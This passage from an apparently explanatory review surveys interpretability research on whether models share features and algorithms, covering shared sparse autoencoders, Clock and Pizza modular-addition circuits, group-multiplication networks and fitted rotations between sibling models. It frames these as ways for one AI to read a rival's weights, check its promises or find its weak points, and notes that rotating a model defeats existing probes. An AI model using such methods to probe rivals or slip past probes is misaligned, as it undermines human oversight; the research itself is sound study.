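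*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to four language models of about a billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The models have different tokenizers, so the researchers cut the text into stretches that ended at the same point for every model. The shared SAE captured 80% of the variation in the models' activations, compared with 83% for SAEs made separately for each model. Of the 128 features most active in each model's encoder for a piece of text, about 59 were common to all four models.

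After training, Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and attached new models by training only an encoder and decoder for each. They tried Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a descendant of one of the original four models, and Hunyuan-1.8B, from a different laboratory. The frozen dictionary worked about as well as a dedicated SAE for both, with relative scores of 1.006 for the descendant and 1.010 for Hunyuan. On this measure, being related gave no advantage. The comparison does not show how either model would do without fitting, where a descendant should have the biggest lead. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) also reports a single SAE that serves several model families, using fitted maps into a common space.

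Ognev and colleagues went further than the earlier studies in testing what the features do. Steering with a shared feature pushed all four models towards the same concept. But a score for how each feature affects the output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models, and the researchers call the functional match partial. Only about 17% of the shared features had a shared description that fitted well in at least one model, although most of those descriptions carried over to the others.

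Bangachev and colleagues offer an account of what such models have in common:

f(X) = A(Z(X) ⊙ M) + η

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros recording which attributes the input X has, such as "animal" or "furry". It is the same for every model. M is how strongly a particular model represents each attribute, A contains the directions that model uses for them, and η is error. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each entry of Z by the matching entry of M. If this is right, an AI that has studied one model knows roughly which attributes to look for in another, but it still has to find that model's directions.

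Researchers also found that models agree more about common words than rare ones, probably because each model has seen too few examples of the rare ones to represent them accurately. Convergence may therefore help a reader least with unusual things, such as an obscure phrase that triggers a backdoor.

### What complete convergence would mean for rivals

If capable models converged completely, an AI's advantage in reading a rival's weights would depend on its capability and computing power, and its lineage would hardly matter. A strong AI from an unrelated laboratory would read the rival better than a weak one fine-tuned from the same base model as the rival. Lineage might even be a poor guide to similarity, because if models converge as they become more capable, two strong unrelated models could be more alike than either is to its own small predecessor.

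Developers could not protect a model by giving it an unusual architecture, because anyone could practise reading an open model's weights and apply what they learned to the unusual one. The hoped-for benefits for bargaining would also extend to unrelated AIs, since any two capable AIs with access to each other's weights would have a similar chance of checking each other's promises.

Even if capable models converge up to a transform, an unrelated reader still has to work out that transform, for example by running both models on the same inputs and fitting a map between their activations. A descendant might be able to skip this step.

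### What the evidence leaves open

Defenders of this view first need to show that capability causes the convergence. The models in these studies mostly learned from similar data, and even models from rival companies share design ideas. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' shared preferences and the available hardware may also be making models more alike. In that case, supposedly unrelated models are alike partly because they are distantly related, and a capable AI with a very different training history might be much harder to read.

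Proponents of this view also need to show that convergence covers mechanisms, meaning how a model gets from its input to a decision. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) tested 16 language models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 reasoning problems. The models' representations were most alike on the problems where their reasoning failed. The similarity collapsed once the models began generating their answers, and the information they shared did not causally drive those answers. The proposed explanation is that hard problems spread a model's attention thinly over the text, which makes representations look alike whatever strategy the model has learned. The paper concludes that findings about how models process input carry over between architectures, but findings about their reasoning circuits do not. The mechanism in Mamba shows that some simple circuits do carry over, but how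 far this extends to complex reasoning is an open question.

Correlated activity also doesn't settle what a feature represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If a state occurs when either of two things is present, we can't tell from correlation alone which one it represents. An AI could therefore match its own feature for "this is a test" with a rival's feature for "this prompt looks artificial", just as a verbalizer can confuse the two within a single model.

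The gap is widest for dispositions, such as whether a model keeps its promises. Huh and colleagues' reasons for convergence concern the knowledge a model needs to perform many tasks, and a model that understands promises accurately could still either keep or break them. Developers might train their models towards similar dispositions, but the similarity would then come from similar training rather than capability. A direct test would be to find a feature that makes one model break promises, locate its counterpart in an unrelated model, and see whether changing it there has the same effect.

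## The view that models trained alike still learn different features and algorithms

Supporters of the third view doubt the convergence argument's assumption that training can lead a capable network to only a few good solutions. Several mechanisms can produce the same correct answers, and once a network gets everything right, its training loss is nearly the same whichever mechanism it uses. Small design choices or the random starting weights could then determine which one it learns. On this view, a developer who copied a rival's recipe exactly would get a model with the same abilities but unfamiliar internals.

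Researchers can rarely identify a whole algorithm in a large language model, so the clearest evidence comes from tiny networks trained on exact mathematical tasks.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 5 + 9 = 2 (mod 12). Networks that learn this task often represent the numbers as points on a circle. With 12 numbers, the points are 30 degrees apart, so 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a network can compute the answer from these points.

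The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the angles. The sum is 420 degrees, or one full turn plus 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is the position of 2. A network works with the coordinates of the points and has no direct access to their angles, so it needs the identities

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 150 and 270 degrees, these identities give 0.5 and 0.866, the coordinates of the point at 60 degrees. Each identity multiplies a number from one input by a number from the other, which a transformer can do using attention.

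The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their coordinates are (−0.866, 0.5) and (0, −1), so the midpoint is (−0.433, −0.25). It lies at 210 degrees, at a distance of 0.5 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, which again corresponds to the answer 2.

The doubling matters because pairs with the same answer can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. For example, 0 + 2 also equals 2, and its midpoint is at 30 degrees, opposite 210. Doubling either angle gives 60 degrees. The midpoints for any one answer lie on a line through the centre, and the area closest to that line looks like two opposite slices of pizza. This method needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily.

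Pizza fails when the inputs are opposite each other on the circle. The points for 0 and 6 are at 0 and 180 degrees, so their midpoint is the circle's centre, which has no angle to double. The midpoint is the same for 1 and 7 and for 2 and 8, even though the three answers are 6, 8 and 10. The Clock still works for these inputs because it adds the angles. For 0 and 6, that gives 180 degrees, the position of 6.

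Pairs that are nearly opposite give Pizza a weak signal. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the score that each algorithm gives to a candidate answer c is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 1 when the inputs are equal, 0.5 when they are 5 and 9, and 0 when they are 0 and 6.

Networks avoid this problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. Zhong and colleagues trained theirs on addition mod 59, where 0 and 29 are nearly opposite, 177 degrees apart. On a second circle, where each number's angle is doubled, 0 and 29 almost coincide. The Pizza network they studied most closely scored 32.8% with one circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with six. Their Clock network needed only three circles to reach 100%.

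### What decides between them

To see which algorithm a network would learn, Zhong and colleagues trained small transformers with different amounts of attention. They replaced each attention pattern M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J gives every token the same weight. A network with α = 0 cannot use attention to multiply its inputs, and one with α = 1 is a standard transformer. They also varied the width of the networks from 32 to 512 and the depth from one layer to four.

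Among one-layer networks that arranged the numbers in clean circles, those with low α mostly learned Pizza and those with high α mostly learned Clock, with a sharp switch in between. The switch occurred at a higher α in wider networks. All of these networks answered every test question correctly, so measuring their accuracy would not reveal which algorithm each had learned.

A network's design did not fully determine what it learned. The researchers needed several tries to train a standard transformer of width 1,024 that learned a clean version of the Pizza algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, passed a strict test for whether they arranged the numbers in circles. The others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the workings of those networks for later study.

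A single network could also run the Pizza algorithm on several circles in parallel. The researchers suggested that networks near the switch between Clock and Pizza might use a Clock on one circle and a Pizza on another, but they did not demonstrate a case.

This is the best-known evidence for the third view, but most of it concerns networks with slightly different architectures. It suggests that having almost the same design as another AI may not make that AI's weights easier to read. The evidence about siblings, which have exactly the same design, comes mainly from another task.

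### Two readings of the same networks

There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and doing one reordering after another always has the same effect as a single one of the 120. Mathematicians call this set of reorderings the group S₅ and call combining two of them multiplication. A network can learn this multiplication by taking two reorderings as input and outputting the result.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued that networks do this with matrices. In mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each reordering a, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the reorderings. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer c the score

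tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

Here c⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. When c is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the highest possible score. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined in detail, scores from two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the outputs. Deleting the matching parts of the network's activations made it perform much worse.

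In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues copied this set-up but came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that respond to simple facts about the result, such as whether the object in position 1 ends up in position 5. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from one trivial case.

Suppose the first reordering moves that object to position 2. The object will end up in position 5 only if the second reordering takes position 2 to position 5. The neuron receives one number from each reordering, and the two numbers cancel only if the positions match. When they match, the first might contribute +2 and the second −2. If the second reordering takes position 4 to position 5 instead, it contributes +2, the total is 4, and the neuron fires, ruling out that the object ends up in position 5. Twenty-five facts about which object ends up in which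 position are enough to identify any reordering. The reorderings that share such a fact form a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅. In 126 of them, removing every neuron that did not fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. An ordinary neuron outputs zero when its total is negative, so it misses about half of the mismatches. The coset account therefore predicted that loss would fall if the neurons output the absolute value of the total instead. The loss did fall when the researchers made this change in the finished networks, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

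Much of the evidence for the matrix account fits the coset account equally well. The more cosets a candidate answer shares with the right one, the higher its matrix score tends to be, so a network that only counts cosets will look as if it computes the matrix score.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) partly reconciled the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that the networks learn small sets of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. For S₅, one such set has five evenly spaced vectors. Where a matrix sends a given vector depends only on which coset the matrix's group element belongs to, so the same weights show traces of both representations and cosets.

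The team tested this explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the S₅ networks and ran three times faster than checking every input. For the other S₅ networks, the explanation may be incomplete or the proof may be too loose. The team could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone.

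Both teams in this dispute studied the same kind of network but interpreted it differently, even though the networks were tiny and the researchers could see every weight. Their disagreement is therefore not evidence that networks diverge, though people sometimes cite it that way. An AI could similarly misunderstand its own mechanism, look for that mechanism in a model with the same architecture and training, and find correlations that seemed to confirm the error.

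### How much depends on the random seed

Chughtai and colleagues also trained 50 networks on S₅ with the same architecture and data, changing only the random seed. The networks most often learned two representations. One records whether a reordering amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, and the other is the four-dimensional standard representation. But some runs learned other representations, some learned more than two, and the order in which they appeared during training varied. The researchers concluded that weak universality holds on this task but strong universality fails, because the networks' mechanisms all come from one family, but which of them a given run learns is somewhat arbitrary.

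Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, found less variety on the same task. They used the task's symmetry to calculate, before training, which parts of a network's embedding space could support a full solution. For S₅, the two smallest candidates each took up 16 of the 120 dimensions. All 20 runs favoured the same one, even when the random starting weights gave the other a slight lead.

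The starting weights could still change the outcome. A random start puts about 13% of the embedding in each candidate space. When Jeong and colleagues raised the less popular candidate's share to 15%, three of ten runs switched to it, and at 18% all ten did. Ordinary random starts apparently don't vary enough to cause this switch.

The runs also varied more than the main result suggests. In the median run, 90.5% of the final embedding lay in the favoured space, but in eight of the 20 runs the share was only 33% to 58%. Those eight networks still solved the task, so they may have been using other components too. That would fit the earlier finding that sibling networks usually share a main representation and differ in what they add to it.

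In both studies, the task allows only a few mechanisms, and chance affects which ones a network learns. A reader with a list of them can check another network trained the same way for each one, which is much easier than starting from nothing. However, Jeong and colleagues could calculate their list only because their task has an exact symmetry. Nobody knows how to make such a list for negotiation or deception.

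### One algorithm beneath the variants

Another reply to the third view is that the variants are all versions of one algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that networks use an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a modular sum into smaller ones. To find 5 + 9 (mod 12), for example, one can divide the sum by 3 and by 4, which leaves a remainder of 2 each time. The first remainder narrows the answer to 2, 5, 8 or 11, and the second to 2, 6 or 10, so the answer must be 2.

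The exact method doesn't work for a prime number such as 67, because a prime can't be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, sets of numbers that sit close together on one of the network's circles. Suppose a circle has frequency 11, meaning that adding 1 moves a point 11/67 of the way round. Adding 6 then moves it 66/67 of the way round, almost back to where it started, so numbers six apart are neighbours. Neurons that respond most to 20 on this circle will therefore also respond strongly to 14 and 26. A circle with another frequency groups 20 with different numbers.

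The network adds up the evidence from all its circles. For inputs a and b, modulus n and frequencies f, the score for a candidate c is roughly

h(c) = Σ cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n)

Every term peaks at the right answer. A wrong answer may score well on some circles, but it scores badly on others. The researchers proved that the number of circles needed for the right answer to score clearly highest grows only with the logarithm of n, and the number that trained networks used grew the same way. They tested transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In most settings, they could replace the neurons' responses with fitted waves without reducing accuracy.

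An overlapping team then questioned whether Clock and Pizza are different even in their details. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues describe the input to a typical first-layer neuron as

N(a, b) = cos(2πfa/n + φ_L) + cos(2πfb/n + φ_R)

where φ_L and φ_R shift the two waves. If the two shifts are equal for every neuron on a circle, those neurons depend only on the sum of the two embedded points. That sum is just twice Pizza's midpoint. Across hundreds of trained networks the shifts were usually close to equal, whether the network had standard or constant attention.

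Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also analyzed the Clock network that Zhong's team had released. For the circle they examined, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points filled a disc, as in a Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock as originally described is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

This undermines the third view's most famous example, though some differences remain. Zhong's team had found that the strength of the Pizza network's correct outputs depended heavily on the distance between the inputs, while the Clock network's did not, so the two are not interchangeable. Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together also learn a different shape. Their points form a torus, a doughnut-like surface that becomes the Pizza disc when flattened.

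The claim of one universal algorithm is also weaker than it sounds. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their proof about approximate cosets applies to any neuron with a wave-shaped response. The proof therefore adds little to the important finding, which is that the neurons do respond in waves. Their algorithm also lets the frequencies vary at random, so two models trained alike could both follow it and have no frequency in common.

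### What level of agreement a reader needs

Suppose an AI has worked out that its own network adds numbers mod 59 using circles with frequencies 3, 17 and 44, and it then obtains the weights of a sibling that uses 5, 12 and 26. Because the two networks share the same abstract algorithm, the AI already knows to look for circles, and it can find the new frequencies almost at once by running a Fourier transform on the sibling's embeddings.

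Shared architecture and training aren't enough to let an AI reuse a tool unchanged. A probe built to read the circle with frequency 17 would find nothing useful in the sibling model, so the AI would have to fit a new one.

Finding weak points in a similarly trained rival requires the two AIs to match in even more detail. An AI that assumed its rival used the Clock algorithm would expect it to be equally reliable on all pairs of numbers. If the rival used the Pizza algorithm instead, damage to one of its circles would mostly cause errors on pairs that were nearly opposite on the remaining circles, and the AI would not know to test those pairs.

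McCracken and colleagues found the same abstract algorithm in networks with quite different architectures, so an AI could learn it by studying any network that does the task. Any extra advantage that the same architecture and data give an AI in reading another's weights should come from shared details such as frequencies, which can change with the random seed.

The same problem would arise with promises. Two sibling models might both compare the gain from breaking a promise with the penalty for being caught. A reader who knew this would know what to look for, but the main task is to predict when the rival would break a promise, and that could depend on details that differ between training runs. This is a guess by analogy, since nobody has identified the algorithm a language model uses to decide whether to keep a promise.

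### Different readings of one model

Even two analyses of the same model can disagree because of the tool used. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained several sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same model, using the same text in the same order, and changed only the seed that set each SAE's starting weights.

To compare two SAEs, they paired each feature in one with a different feature in the other to make the total similarity as high as possible. They did this once with the directions an SAE uses to detect features and once with the directions it uses to rebuild the activations. A feature counted as shared if both methods gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time (1 means that two directions are identical). On one part of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only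 30% of them. On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42%.

The language model was identical each time, so these figures measure how unstable the tool is. They are not evidence that separately trained models differ.

The unshared features were often meaningful. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only that description, a language model could tell with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated the feature. The second SAE had nothing similar. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. They conclude that researchers should treat an SAE as a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than as a complete list of the features the model uses.

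The instability depends on how the SAE is built and trained. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. An older type of SAE was more stable than the newer one used for the main results. Earlier studies that used smaller SAEs of the older type on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

Suppose two AIs each train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same rival model and then compare their lists of features. Most features on one list could be missing from the other, even if neither AI made a mistake. So if an AI finds no feature for breaking promises, that is only weak evidence that the rival lacks one.

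The problem gets worse if each AI trains an SAE on itself to find out how alike they are, because a low overlap between the SAEs' features could come from differences in the models or in the SAEs. To tell which, the AIs would need to know how closely two SAEs trained on the same model agree. Wang and colleagues included this baseline when they compared Pythia with Mamba.

The AIs could also agree to start their SAEs from the same seed, but this can make results look more consistent than they are. Paulo and Belrose point to a study that matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. They learned that every SAE in the collection the study used had started from the same seed, and they think the result probably depended on that.

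### Siblings among language models

Researchers don't have a complete learned algorithm to compare across two large language models, so the evidence on siblings is less direct. The sibling runs in *PolyPythias* agreed only moderately on individual science questions, and different internal mechanisms could explain this. But these models are small and were probably unsure of many answers, so tiny differences could have changed which answers they chose.

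The feature comparisons by Wang and colleagues give the third view less support. Siblings' features matched almost as well as those from two sets of SAEs on the same model. The gap in average correlation was smaller for the models with 2.8 billion parameters (0.031) than for the small ones (0.081), so larger siblings may be more alike. Part of the remaining gap could come from a change of coordinates that leaves the structure intact.

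But these scores mostly reflect simple features, and models can use the same features differently. The Clock and Pizza algorithms that Zhong's team described both start from numbers arranged in circles. Comparing those circles would show a close match, but it would not show how differently the two algorithms use them.

Huh and colleagues' argument about multiple tasks is also a reason for caution in applying the toy results to language models, because a network that only has to add numbers can do it in any way that works. But a language model probably contains many small mechanisms, and chance could affect each one separately. If so, a model reading a sibling's weights would recognise most of what it found but could still be wrong about the particular mechanism it needed to understand.

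## Whether separately trained siblings differ only by a change of coordinates

Separately trained sibling models could differ only in their coordinates, just as two surveyors who lay their grids over a city at different angles record different coordinates for the same buildings. An AI that worked out how a sibling's coordinates relate to its own could then reuse what it had learned about itself to read the sibling. But if the siblings had learned different algorithms, no change of coordinates would make them match.

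### Different weights, same function

The simplest change is to reorder a layer's hidden units. Suppose a layer computes

z = σ(Wx + b)

where σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately, and the next layer reads z with a matrix W₂. If a matrix P reorders the units, then replacing W with PW, b with Pb and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves the network's output the same for every input. A layer with m units has m! orderings, which is 6 for three units. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number at about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three layers of 512 units. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸² atoms. Which of these equivalent versions a training run reaches depends only on its random seed.

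The residual stream allows more than reordering, because no nonlinear function acts on its coordinates one at a time. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that one can rotate the whole stream by any orthogonal matrix Q without changing the model's output. Orthogonal means that QᵀQ = I, so Q preserves lengths and angles (it may also include a reflection). Every matrix W that writes to the stream becomes QW, and every matrix W that reads from it becomes WQᵀ. The two changes cancel:

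(WQᵀ)(Qh) = Wh

For example, suppose the stream has two coordinates and the activation is (3, 1). A probe with direction (1, 0) gives 3. Rotating the stream by 90 degrees moves the activation to (−1, 3), and the old probe gives −1. Anyone relying on it would conclude that the property was absent or reversed. If the probe is rotated the same way, it becomes (0, 1) and gives 3 again.

The proof holds only under a condition on normalization, the step that rescales the stream before each block reads it. RMSNorm divides the vector by a measure of its length, which rotation doesn't change. Most models then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Those gains must first be merged into the matrices that read the stream, because stretching the coordinates before a rotation gives a different result from stretching them after it. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates,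 and Ashkboos and colleagues fold that subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. If the subtraction isn't folded in, according to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), the only rotations that work are those that keep or reverse the direction (1, 1, …, 1). In a stream with 512 coordinates, that still leaves 511 dimensions free to rotate.

Ashkboos and colleagues used this freedom to compress models. They rotated the activations of Llama 2 70B so that the least important directions lined up with individual coordinates, then deleted those coordinates. The model kept 99% of its performance with up to 25% of its weights removed.

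A developer could also rotate a model to disguise it. If a firm fine-tuned an open base model and published a rotated copy, the copy would perform as well as the unrotated model, but probes built for the base would stop working on it. The disguise would be weak because the rotation is easy to find.

### Fitting a rotation

A reader with both models can run them on the same text and look for the rotation that best turns one model's activations into the other's. Let each column of A be the first model's activation at one token, and let the same column of B be the second model's, after subtracting each model's average. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to choose Q to minimise

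‖QA − B‖², subject to QᵀQ = I

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Expanding the square gives

‖QA − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(QᵀBAᵀ)

where tr adds up the diagonal. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q makes that trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any square matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. Here it gives BAᵀ = USVᵀ, where S is diagonal and its entries sᵢ are never negative. The trace then becomes

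tr(QᵀUSVᵀ) = Σᵢ sᵢMᵢᵢ, where M = VᵀQᵀU

M is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every Mᵢᵢ equals 1, which makes M the identity matrix and gives

Q = UVᵀ

If the second model is a rotated copy of the first, this recovers the rotation exactly, as long as the activations vary in every direction. For siblings, it finds the best-fitting rotation, which may still fit poorly.

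The distance between Q and the identity matrix I, which changes nothing, is one measure of how far apart two models' coordinates are. With d coordinates,

‖Q − I‖² = ‖Q‖² + ‖I‖² − 2 tr(Q) = 2d − 2 tr(Q)

because every row of Q and of I has length 1. In a random rotation, the diagonal entries are as likely to be negative as positive, and their sum is typically about 1 in size however large d is. The distance is therefore close to √(2d), or 32 when d = 512.

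### An experiment on siblings

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, looked for such rotations between siblings at two scales: toy transformers with about 104,000 weights that track the nesting depth and validity of bracket strings, and nine Pythia-70m runs. McCann trained an SAE on one model's residual stream and applied it to the model's siblings, before and after fitting a rotation.

The score is explained variance. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always guessing the average activation scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

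| Siblings | Score without rotation | Score after rotation | Distance from identity | Distance if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys with shared input and output weights | Below 0 at every internal point | 0.976 to 0.990 | 9.4 to 10.7 | 11.3 |
| Toys that share no weights | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 10.8 to 11.25 | 11.3 |
| Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 31.99 on average | 32 |

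With a rotation, the SAE worked nearly as well on the Pythia siblings as on its own model, but without one it was useless in all but the earliest layers. Fitting each rotation took one batch of text and no retraining, and the main experiments ran in about nine hours on a consumer graphics card.

The toys in the first group were not fully independent, because McCann copied one toy's trained input and output weights into the other four and froze them to make the remaining weights easier to compare. The second group gave almost the same result without this copying, so the shared weights don't explain the recovery.

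McCann concludes that siblings compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates, and that moving an interpretation from one to another takes a single matrix multiplication. The evidence from steering is weaker. McCann built steering vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers in one Pythia run and added them to its siblings. The vectors changed the siblings' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's, which looks more like disruption than control. But McCann did not rotate the vectors before adding them. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the work, predicts that steering will improve after rotation.

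### Good reconstruction without matching features

A high reconstruction score doesn't show that siblings have the same features. On the toy models, McCann also gave the SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the reconstructions scored 0.94 to 0.98.

McCann uses this result to stress how badly the unrotated siblings do, but it also makes the recovery less impressive. The SAE has eight times as many features as the stream has coordinates, so it can apparently rebuild almost any vector from a distribution of the right shape, even noise, which has no features to find. Rotating a sibling's activations into alignment could therefore produce most of the recovery by itself. McCann reports this baseline only for the toy models, so it is unclear how much of the Pythia result it would explain.

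A stricter test checks whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. McCann ran one SAE on the original model's activations and on a sibling's rotated activations, then correlated each feature's strength in the two. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. The toy models averaged 0.27 to 0.74. Rotation recovers some shared structure but leaves many features without a good match.

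Wang and colleagues found higher correlations between siblings, but they trained new SAEs on the second run and let each feature match one in any layer. Their results show that similar features exist somewhere in the sibling. McCann's test measures how many of those features a reader can find with a rotation alone.

Some of the gap may come from allowing only a rotation. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared separately trained models that each knew one language. Using one model's activation for a text to pick out its translation in another model worked 0.2% of the time without any map and 88.7% of the time after a rotation. A more flexible map, which can also stretch and shift, cut the remaining squared error from 0.689 to 0.439, though it was worse at picking out translations. These models had different training data, so they weren't siblings, but the result suggests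 that a rotation can match most translations and still leave a real difference between the models.

SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds learn different features, but those features can still occupy the same space. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared SAEs from 96 seeds and found that the features that rarely reappear still span nearly the same subspace each time. Two siblings might likewise divide up one space in different ways.

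One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia run and compared their decoder directions, which the SAEs use to rebuild activations. Before any rotation, the directions in one SAE had close matches in the others, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. With about 4,000 features in 512 dimensions, the best match by chance would have a similarity below 0.2. McCann suggests that the decoders line up while the encoders, which detect features, read from a rotated frame. But both work in the coordinates of the same residual stream, so a random rotation should misalign both.

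One possible cause is that the SAEs all started from the same random weights and kept much of them, which would make their decoders look alike whatever the models had learned. This is a guess, but retraining the SAEs from different seeds would be an easy way to check it.

McCann also says that research on shared SAE features relies almost entirely on decoder similarity. That is unfair to Lan and colleagues, whose measures are unaffected by rotation.

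### How random the rotation is

A distance of 32 from the identity is weak evidence that Q is random, because any Q whose diagonal sums to zero is that far away. For example, a Q that only moves every coordinate to a new position is exactly 32 away. McCann therefore made two further checks. Any rotation can be broken down into turns within separate planes, and the angles of Q's turns followed the same distribution as in random rotations. The nearest reordering of the coordinates was 29.6 away from Q, about the distance expected by chance.

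However, noise can make a fitted rotation look random. The SVD fits every direction, including those in which the activations hardly vary, and there the fit depends mostly on noise. This seems to have affected McCann's comparison of two checkpoints from one toy run. At the input embedding, the fitted rotation was 10.4 from the identity, close to the 11.3 for a random rotation. Yet an SAE from one checkpoint scored at least 0.90 on the other with no rotation, so the directions that carried most of the variation can't have moved much.

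de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested directly whether the coordinates are arbitrary. They ran 12 language models on 627 sentences, paired each coordinate in one model with the most correlated coordinate in another, and checked the pairs on sentences they had held back. If the coordinates were arbitrary, rotating one of the models at random would make no difference. Instead, the average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25, and it fell in all 12 comparisons. The best rotation they could fit did far better than either, so most of the shared structure does not line up with the coordinates.

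Two Pythia-160M runs that differed only in their seeds had the highest correlation, 0.30. But a random rotation lowered that correlation about as much as it did for models from different families. Sharing an architecture and data made the models more alike overall, but didn't noticeably increase how closely their individual coordinates corresponded.

In Pythia models of five sizes, the effect was close to zero before training and grew during training. de Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam, a common training algorithm, may cause this. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, which gives the coordinate axes a special role that the architecture doesn't. In practice the effect is so small that a reader still has to fit a map.

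### Aligning the weights themselves

Different weights can produce the same activations on ordinary text, so matching activations don't imply matching weights. McCann also tried to align the toy models' weights by reordering attention heads and hidden units, rescaling units, and rotating both the heads and the residual stream. Before the analysis, McCann had set a mean squared error of 0.001 as the standard for a match. After the best alignments, the worst-matched matrix in each of the four siblings still had an error of 0.26 to 0.30. Searching for a rotation to fit both weights and activations made both fits worse.

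Part of this failure may come from weights that do almost nothing. Removing either of two attention heads in the toy model had almost no effect, but their weights were about as large as those of useful heads, and nothing in training pushed them to match across siblings. The frozen input and output weights also complicate alignment, because they are already identical across siblings and rotating the stream makes them differ. The search may also have missed a good alignment.

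McCann also used one toy model's internals to predict how much removing each of ten components would harm its aligned siblings. The predictions correlated with the results at only 0.52 to 0.69. Either the alignment paired the wrong components, or the siblings divide the work differently among their components.

Earlier research on alignment used a more forgiving standard. Instead of requiring two sets of weights to become equal, researchers tested whether mixtures of them still worked, as Kwok and colleagues did with their copied networks. For networks A and B with loss L, the loss barrier is

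max over λ of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½(L(A) + L(B))

where λ runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is about zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity, meaning that every mixture on the straight line between them works about as well as the originals. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most separately trained networks would have this property once someone put their hidden units in the right order.

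Ainsworth and colleagues developed fast methods for finding a good order for the neurons. These methods eliminated the barrier between wide ResNets, a type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Narrower networks kept a barrier, and on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, reordering removed only 67% of the barrier. The researchers also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering could connect. Connectivity therefore depends on the solutions that ordinary training tends to find, not on the architecture alone.

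Reordering was not enough for transformers. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained two small GPT-2-style models separately and measured a barrier of 4.35 when they mixed the weights directly. Learning the best reordering cut the barrier to 1.58, and allowing the residual stream to rotate cut it to 0.41. For small vision transformers, the same method removed the barrier. The angles of the turns in their initial rotation were spread roughly evenly, much as in McCann's experiment.

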